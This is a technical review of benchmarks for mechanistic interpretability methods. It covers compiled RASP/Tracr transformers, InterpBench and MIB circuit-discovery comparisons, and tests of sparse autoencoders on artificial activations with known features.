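Tracr automates these steps. It builds a graph of the program's operations, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table for categories and uses straight-line segments to approximate functions of numbers. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head. Tracr then assigns these parts to layers and fills in the weights. Lindner and colleagues compiled several programs, including ones that sort numbers and check whether parentheses balance.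 To sort a list without duplicates, the model counts how many numbers are no larger than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. A second attention layer then moves the number there.

Writing RASP is slow because ordinary programming habits don't carry over. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried using language models to write it. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, was given 20 example programs and up to five attempts per task. It solved 57 of 101 tasks, compared with 96% in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand and published 121 in total. They checked each program and its compiled transformer against 1,000 input-output pairs. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43.

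Unlike trained weights, most compiled weights are zero, as are most of the activations. Each variable has its own direction, whereas trained networks are thought to store many features in superposition, meaning in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues made their models somewhat more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. However, components that did nothing before compression remained unused.

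Thurnherr and Scheurer conclude that compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Like Zhang and colleagues with their hand-set image classifier, they treat a method's failure as stronger evidence than its success. But even a failure may not be informative. An SAE, for instance, is designed to separate overlapping features, so its performance on a network without overlapping features is weak evidence of how it would perform on other networks.

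### Swapping one variable

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether part of a network plays the role of a variable in a program. They run the program on a base input, but give one variable the value it has for a source input. Then they use activation patching to make the same change in the network, at the component that is supposed to compute that variable, and compare the network's output with the program's.

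One of the programs in InterpBench calculates the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets. Suppose that one attention head computes each fraction. These are the values at the last token:

| Input | Fraction of "(" | Fraction of ")" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: ( | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Source: ) ) ) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Base, with the fraction of "(" from the source | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

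If the network follows the program, copying the first head's activation from the source should change its output to −1/3. The swap can also distinguish two algorithms that ordinary input-output tests cannot, because they always give the same answers. When the input contains only brackets, a network could also get the correct output by doubling the fraction of "(" and subtracting 1. That network would output −1 after the swap.

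Let $A$ be the program, $M$ the network, $b$ a base input and $s$ a source input. Let $v$ be a variable in the program, $h$ the component that should compute it, and $u$ a component that should play no part. The two accuracy measures are the shares of swaps for which these equations hold:

$$\text{IIA}: \; M_{h\leftarrow h(s)}(b) = A_{v\leftarrow v(s)}(b), \qquad \text{SIIA}: \; M_{u\leftarrow u(s)}(b) = M(b).$$

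IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy, and the S for strict. The strict measure is necessary because a network can pass the first test even if other components also affect its output. For example, suppose a program computes $3x+2$, and a network adds up three units with the values $3x+2$, $x$ and $-x$. Only the first unit should affect the output. For $x=1$ the network correctly outputs 5, and replacing the first unit's value with its value for $x=4$ correctly gives 14. But replacing the second unit's value in the same way gives $5+4-1=8$, when the output should stay at 5.

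### Training ordinary weights to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, used these swaps to train networks. A circuit is the set of components, and connections between them, that produce the behaviour. The training method penalises a network in three cases: when a swap inside the intended circuit affects the network differently from the program, when a swap outside the circuit changes the output, and when the network gives a wrong answer without any swap.

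Gupta and colleagues published 86 models. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs: 26 that GPT-4 helped to write and 59 from TracrBench. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 works out who receives an object in a sentence about two people. The detailed evaluation covers this model and 16 of the others. They trained those 16 until both accuracy measures reached 100% on held-out data.

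The weights of InterpBench models are much closer to those of ordinary networks than the weights of Tracr models are. For the program that calculates the fraction of "x", the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for Tracr and 0.16 for InterpBench. Circuits were usually harder to find in InterpBench models than in the original Tracr models.

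It is less certain that the trained networks follow only the intended circuit. Swapping a single component outside it almost never changed the output. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced all such components at once with their average activations, the outputs changed more. In the network that computes the fraction of "x", no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value, the threshold for counting as unchanged. 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large tolerance for a number between 0 and 1. The models that classify inputs kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy.

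Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can put a network in a state that never occurs normally, so the damage doesn't prove a second mechanism exists. But their training swapped only one outside component at a time, so components that back each other up could go undetected. For the 69 models they added later, they swapped a random half of the outside components together, which discourages such backups.

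### Which methods find the circuit?

Researchers had previously compared circuit-discovery methods on circuits worked out by hand, mainly in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues show why these circuits are a poor standard for judging the methods. Swapping a component inside GPT-2's published circuit changed the output in 2.8% of cases on average, against 0.9% for components outside it. Swapping the first MLP changed the output in 99.9% of cases, but the published circuit did not include it.

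InterpBench tested five methods on the 16 models. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output, replacing the activation that passes along each connection and discarding the connection if this makes little difference. Edge attribution patching applies attribution patching to the connections. A variant with integrated gradients averages the gradient over ten points between two inputs to make the estimate more accurate. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible without harming its performance. It was tested in two versions, one that masks components and one that masks connections.

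The score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. The table compares ACDC's scores with those of the other four:

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |
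| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.099 |

ACDC is clearly better than the first two. Gupta and colleagues also call it significantly better than subnetwork probing on connections, but the difference is below what counts as "small" on the scale they use. It would also no longer be significant after correcting for their ten comparisons between methods.

Plain attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until both accuracy measures were perfect. A method can fail on InterpBench because of a side effect of training that large models don't share. Such a failure would be weaker evidence than Gupta and colleagues suggest when they describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that fails on these small models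 will not be faithful on large ones.

### MIB: a known circuit next to ordinary models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a larger benchmark of interpretability methods. It uses a known circuit only once, in a model trained by Gupta and colleagues' method on the task with two people and an object. The other models are ordinary ones such as GPT-2, and for these Mueller and colleagues measure how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by itself. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and for the answer to an altered input. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

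$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
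| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Trained mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The methods rank differently on the two kinds of score. Patching each connection separately was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Attribution patching with average activations was second best on the known circuit but far behind on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that separate patching did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it was slow. It also measures one connection at a time and can miss what happens when several change together.

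A set of components can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the set the model normally relies on, so a faithful circuit may not be the true one. But the known-circuit column comes from a single small model, and the random ranking's score of 0.44, instead of the expected 0.5, suggests the numbers are noisy. Running the same comparison on all 86 InterpBench models would show whether the disagreement is real.

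### Probes, SAEs and learned alignments

Lindner and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers could use compiled models to test probes and attribution, but few have done so. Almost all the published tests concern circuits, which show where a computation takes place but not what the variables are. Gupta and colleagues left out SAEs because their models have too few features for a meaningful test, and list SAEs and learned alignments as future work.

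*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) is the only test of SAEs on Tracr models. It used them on four compiled programs and identified the working parts of the attention heads perfectly by counting how many different SAE codes each part produced. An idle part of a compiled model is easy to recognise because it writes nothing, whatever the input. The test did not check whether any SAE feature matched a variable such as `is_x`, and an extraction method would need features that do.

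For probes, the closest evidence comes from a transformer that learned from examples to run short programs. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each program line to predict the current value of every variable. The probes were right for at most 31% of the assigned variables, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. Patching did show how information moved through the network. The model may have left each value where it first appeared and fetched it only when needed, instead of keeping a full list at the end of each line. In a compiled model, the researchers would have known where each value was stored.

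Learned alignments come closer to identifying variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a few directions in a layer that together behave like a variable in a program. It rotates the activations, swaps their values along the first few rotated directions between two inputs, and adjusts the rotation until the effect matches that of swapping the variable in the program. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and tested it on trained networks, not compiled ones.

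*MIB* compares DAS with other methods, but again on ordinary language models. The researchers first guess which variables a model uses. For addition, they guess that it carries the one. If they replace the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows the percentage of such swaps that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. The first two columns concern multiple-choice science questions.

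| Method | Gemma: answer letter | Gemma: position of the answer | Gemma: carry | Llama: carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 76 | 31 | 54 |
| Best single units | 82 | 63 | 33 | 47 |
| Best principal components | 78 | 64 | 32 | 37 |
| Best SAE features | 70 | 54 | 32 | 38 |

DAS did best in three of the four cases, and SAE features did no better than the network's raw units. DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions to make these swaps succeed, while the SAEs were trained on general text and the researchers could only choose among their features. The low scores for the carry could mean that the methods failed to find the carry variable or that the models add numbers without using one. A compiled model known to use a carry variable would remove this ambiguity, because a perfect method would score 100% on it.

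Compiled models could also reveal false discoveries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a later competition based on the benchmark, reports large improvements from methods that use nonlinear transformations of the activations. But a more flexible transformation can make a network appear to contain a variable that it doesn't use, much as a powerful probe may compute an answer itself. Researchers could check for this by searching for the variables of a sorting algorithm in a network compiled to count.

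### One behaviour, several algorithms

The models for such a check already exist. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and the other two count and look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva then used Gupta and colleagues' method to train 100 networks for each program. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so one could not tell from their answers which algorithm they followed.

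Sun and Toneva then tried to detect from the activations whether two networks share an algorithm. They made an altered copy of each network by changing only components that don't affect its output, then checked whether each network resembled its own copy more than it resembled the other network. The score is 0 if this was true every time, and 1 if it was true only half the time, as expected by chance for two networks with the same algorithm. Networks that followed the same program scored high. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure picks up broad differences in approach as well as exact matches.

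Networks can also arrive at different algorithms through ordinary training. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction from Tracr, rewriting small trained transformers as programs in a version of RASP. They then removed every line that made little difference to the output. For one four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a text, they cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. A one-layer model for the same task gave an equivalent three-line program.

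They also trained ten networks per task from different random starting points and compared the results:

| Task | Networks decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent character | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Sort numbers | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy a list without repeated tokens | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy a list without repeated pairs of neighbours | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Reverse a list | 9 | 5 | 4 |

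In the task of finding the most frequent character, networks with seven different circuits all followed the same program. A benchmark that scores circuits would treat these as different answers, although they describe the same algorithm. In the copying and reversing tasks, both the circuits and the programs differed. Some of this variation may come from the method, because Huang and colleagues found that changing the pruning strength can also change the program.

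Some networks may have no short program that describes what they do. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least one network still performed well on the longer inputs, and they could decompile a network for each of these tasks. They could also decompile a network for 9 of 14 formal languages. Decompilation failed for the tasks and languages on which no network performed well on the longer inputs. They counted a program as successful if its output matched the network's on at least 90% of inputs, so a successful program can still leave some behaviour unexplained.

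These results compare different networks, but a single network can also have several valid descriptions. According to Sun and Toneva, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) proved that this is a general problem: one algorithm can fit several circuits, and one circuit can fit several algorithms. In the simplest case, the descriptions differ only in wording. If a text contains only brackets, a unit that is active for "(" can be described as detecting either an opening bracket or the absence of a closing one, and no swap can favour either description. More substantial differences can remain when researchers swap only some of the variables. A fair test should therefore accept any account that predicts the results of all the swaps, even if it isn't the program the researchers wrote.

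The problem is smaller for decision concepts, which depend only on how the output responds to changes in the input. All six of Sun and Toneva's programs reject a list with a repeated number, so repetition is a decision concept in every network that correctly implements one of them. Whether the network sorts or counts matters only for explaining how it detects the repetition.

### From program variables to risk and merit

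Researchers can say exactly where a compiled model stores a variable such as `is_x` or a running fraction, which component writes it and which components read it. For an InterpBench model, they can say that single swaps have the effects expected from the program. No other testbed provides such complete ground truth about the steps inside a network. But the networks are tiny, each performs one task, and their variables follow from the tokens by a fixed rule.

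A few of the programs have names that sound like human judgements. One InterpBench model detects spam by looking for words on a list, and another classifies tokens as positive, negative or neutral by looking up emojis. A method that finds the variable "positive" in the second model has found a lookup table, whereas no list of words or emojis could reliably determine whether a restaurant review praises the food.

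The same would be true of a program that assesses loan applications. Suppose it counts missed payments, large debts and recent job losses, and rejects anyone with two or more. The programmer could name this count "risk", and a good method would find it. But the name plays no part in the computation, so the test would be the same if the count were named "merit" or "number of brackets". Success would show that the method can find a count of three known items. In a trained model, a direction that seems to represent risk might combine dozens of clues, some of which the model also uses for other purposes, and people may disagree about which clues belong to the concept. Compiled models don't test whether a method can find such a concept or name it correctly.

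## Artificial activations with known features: tests of sparse autoencoders

An analyst who explains a decision with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can only choose among the features in its dictionary. If none of them represents an applicant's income, switching features off one at a time won't show that the model used income. SAEs added nothing reliable in *Pando* or on CHIVE, and missing features are one possible reason. Researchers can't check whether an SAE is missing features of a real model, because they have no list of that model's features, but they can check this on artificial activations built from features they chose.

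### What an SAE learns

An SAE takes an activation $x$, which is a list of $n$ numbers, and computes a code $z$ with one number for each feature in the dictionary. It then rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and $z_j$ is the amount of direction $j$ in the reconstruction. In the original design, training minimises

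$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a penalty that favours codes whose nonzero entries are few and small. Neither term measures whether the codes match the features that the model uses, but researchers hope that minimising their sum will recover those features.

They need the penalty because superposition, the use of overlapping directions, lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. An activation is then a sum

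$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m > n,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and most of the amounts $a_j$ are zero. With more unknown amounts than numbers in $x$, many different combinations give the same activation.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model of restaurant reviews stores complaints about food, service and noise in only two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart:

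$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

An SAE could instead learn three mixtures, with directions $d_1 = f_1+f_2$ (food and service), $d_2 = f_2+f_3$ (service and noise) and $d_3 = f_1+f_3$ (food and noise). A review with a strong complaint about food and a mild one about service gives the activation $2f_1+f_2 = (1.5,\,0.87)$. The SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly as $2d_1+d_3$, although $d_3$ includes noise, which is absent from the review.

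Both dictionaries can rebuild every activation exactly, so only the penalty can distinguish them:

| Complaints in the review | Activation | Sum of the code, true directions | Sum of the code, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Food (2), service (1) | (1.5, 0.87) | 3 | 3 |
| Food (1), service (1) | (0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 1 |

The true dictionary has the lower penalty when a complaint occurs alone, but the mixtures have the lower penalty when two complaints occur together and their strengths differ by less than a factor of two. If most unhappy diners complain about two things at once, training will favour the wrong dictionary, and the reconstruction will still be perfect.

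Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that if at most $k$ features are active at a time, an activation has only one possible code as long as no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions adds up to zero. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so the code is unique only for $k=1$. With a million features, 100 of them active at once, roughly 920 dimensions would be enough for a unique code, ignoring a constant factor. Many real language models have several thousand. But this result assumes that the directions are already known, and an SAE has to learn them.

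### Good reconstruction, few true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the same number of features and set it to use 20 per activation. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8. The best match among 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.35.

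In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common features were active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| Design | How it limits the code | Recovered, equally common | Recovered, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the 20 largest entries for every activation | 99.9% | 43% |
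| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest entries across a batch, 20 per activation on average | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Sets entries below a learned threshold to zero | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Also makes smaller parts of the dictionary rebuild the activation alone | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs that recovered almost none of the features still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations when features were equally common. When some features were more common than others, all four designs explained about 71%. An analyst with only these figures could not have distinguished TopK's nearly perfect dictionary from one that had recovered almost nothing.

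Korznikov and colleagues' setting was hard. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in their own experiments that recovery became reliable at around $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions, which is about 200 for 20 active features out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues used about half that many. The shortage of dimensions may explain some of the failures, but TopK succeeded, so the directions could be learned from these data.

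When features occurred with unequal frequencies, the recovered ones were almost all among the most common. If they were exactly the most common, the 7% to 9% recovered would account for 50% to 60% of all feature activity, and the 43% recovered by TopK for about 99%. An SAE can therefore describe most of what happens in a network while missing most of its features. This is a problem for an auditor, because the factor that decides a case may be rare, such as a trigger phrase that changes a model's behaviour.

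TopK's success also depends on the setting. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 equally common features active at a time. They measured the average cosine similarity between true and learned directions after pairing them one to one:

| True features | TopK | Original design (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
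| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

With 12,288 features, TopK did hardly better than random directions, which would score about 0.14.

### The encoder and the dictionary

An SAE can fail because its directions are wrong or because its encoder computes the wrong code even when the directions are right. The second failure occurs in the restaurant example if the encoder measures how far the activation extends along each true direction. For equal complaints about food and service, it gets 0.5 for both instead of 1, because the two directions partly cancel. Doubling the encoder's weights corrects this case, but then a complaint about food alone gets 2 instead of 1.

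Choi and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the learned directions and calculating the best code for each activation separately. With 3,072 features, the correlation between TopK's codes and the true amounts rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 features it stayed at 0.02, because a better code cannot make up for wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that calculating each code separately recovered the features almost perfectly when the true directions were given, even with 10,000 features, but hardly helped when an SAE had learned the directions.

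Choi and colleagues propose dropping the encoder and calculating the codes separately throughout training, so that every update to the dictionary uses good codes. They also correct the amounts, which the penalty makes too small, and discourage directions that are active together from becoming too similar. Their method, ConSDL, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those with the largest dictionaries and those with very unequal frequencies. The features in these settings were active independently of each other, though, so the data lacked the frequent combinations that favored mixtures in the restaurant example.

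### Correlations and hierarchies

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes such combinations. It generates activations with 768 dimensions from 16,384 features, about 34 of which are active at a time. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too, and a parent never has two active children at once. The benchmark also adds weak random correlations between features. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to represent every feature.

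Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how well the learned directions match the true ones, and whether each SAE feature is active when its matching true feature is. For the second measure they use the F1 score. They compared five designs:

- Matryoshka SAEs were best on both measures, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although their reconstruction was poor.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other and in the middle.
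- The original design did poorly on all measures.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly.

Supervised linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information, but the SAEs failed to isolate it.

A Matching Pursuit SAE encodes an activation by picking the direction that fits it best, subtracting that part, and repeating the process on the remainder. This method gave good reconstructions but poor features. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As expected, the other SAE designs explained less of the variance as the overlap increased. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its features matched the true ones less well. It had learned to use accidental overlaps between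 directions, which help to reconstruct an activation even when the corresponding features are absent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more flexible ways of computing the code may generally overfit, which could explain why simple encoders are hard to beat. ConSDL is also more flexible than a simple encoder, yet it recovered the true features in its own tests. Running it on *SynthSAEBench* would show whether it also works with hierarchies of features.

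The ranking of the designs is not settled either. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same artificial data, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 active features, its average similarity to the true directions was 0.31, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included TopK, and the two teams used different training settings and somewhat different scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also changed how Matryoshka SAEs revive features that are almost never active, which improved their results. How an SAE is trained may therefore matter as much as its design.

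### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

On real activations, researchers judge SAEs by indirect benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE must have learned anything to score well on these. Using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they trained SAEs with one part fixed at or kept close to its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions stayed random. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stayed random. In the soft-frozen version, the dictionary directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

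These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma. Probing measures how accurately a single SAE feature predicts a concept, such as a text's language. Guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing tests whether swapping SAE features can, for example, make the model say Paris is in Japan without changing which language it says people there speak.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
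|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A fourth benchmark measures how well a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict when that feature is active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes close on causal editing. Across all layers, models and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

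The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature it needs to represent. Both versions with a restricted decoder also have a fully trainable encoder, which alone determines when a feature is active and therefore how well it does on probing and description. The frozen encoder is the strictest baseline for these two benchmarks, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for description. The experiment shows that an SAE can get a respectable benchmark score with a largely random dictionary, so the score alone is weak evidence that the dictionary is right, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

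### Scoring the benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested SAE benchmarks on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added an "oracle" SAE whose features were the 4,096 most common true ones. He also included three degraded SAEs, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the features. A good benchmark should rank these SAEs roughly by how well they match the true features.

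Artificial activations with known features could be used to test three benchmarks from SAEBench, the standard collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Sparse probing tests how well a few SAE features predict a concept. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the SAE features that matter most to a probe for one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts still work. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on data in which two concepts always occur together. It then switches off the SAE features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

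The table shows the rank correlation between each benchmark's score and the match with the true directions, depending on how many SAE features the benchmark uses or switches off:

| Benchmark (number of SAE features) | Few | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

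The sparse probing figures are for concepts that combine several features, some of which are too rare for the SAE's dictionary. Sparse probing tracked the ground truth best, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. For concepts made up of a single common feature, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 features, although their similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also doesn't use the decoder, so shuffling an SAE's directions doesn't change its score.

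On spurious correlation removal, the perfect oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at the usual setting of ten features. This is probably because the oracle needs only one feature for the unwanted concept, so switching off nine more removes other true features that the probe may need. Switching off 500 does much more damage, which would also explain why better SAEs scored worse at that setting.

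Chanin found similar problems on Gemma-2-2B. When the benchmarks switched off 500 features, scores for both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as training went on, as if untrained SAEs were better than trained ones. Repeated runs on the same SAE gave different results. For standard sparse probing with one feature, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder in the table above was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, but this much noise could still easily hide a real advantage. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, lowers the threshold to 0.004, and Chanin considers it the most reliable benchmark he tested.

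He could not check the description and causal editing benchmarks this way, because artificial features have no meaning in words and no language model produces an output from them.

### When concepts are curves

All these tests assume that activations are sums of a few straight directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts have a different shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week lie on a loop, and years, temperatures and ages form curves. Moving an activation along such a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the model seems to use the shape.

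A curve has no single correct direction for an SAE to find. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Llama covered each curve with many overlapping features. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Two SAEs can divide up the same curve differently without either being wrong. Low agreement between SAEs trained on the same model is therefore weaker evidence of failure than low recovery of the known directions in artificial data.

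Curves also make it harder to find the concepts a model uses to make decisions. Suppose a lender's model uses the applicant's age, and an SAE has separate features for people in their twenties, thirties and so on. Switching off one of these features affects only some applicants, so the feature may look unimportant. An analyst who ranks features individually could miss that the model uses age, even though the SAE has preserved the information.

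Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs fail even when every feature is a straight direction, so curved concepts can't fully explain the failures. They describe their benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the artificial data are easier than real activations in every respect, which nobody can confirm. They set the overlap between features to the level they would expect if Gemma-2-2B stored a billion features, but the true number is unknown. If it is much smaller, real activations could be easier than the artificial ones.

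In the benchmark's favour, it reproduces patterns seen on language models, such as the strong probing results of Matryoshka SAEs and the weak ones of Matching Pursuit. Success on artificial data transfers less well to real models. TopK's advantage in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions did about as well as the trained one. ConSDL found nearly identical dictionaries in repeated runs on artificial data, but on four small language and vision models the average similarity between runs was 0.84. Choi and colleagues list curved concepts among the possible reasons for the lower similarity.

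Bhalla and colleagues propose searching for groups of SAE features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. On Llama, this recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without any labels. They consider the method unreliable because many SAE features respond to several unrelated things. But it would let the lender's auditor run a better test by changing all the age features together and checking whether the decision changes.
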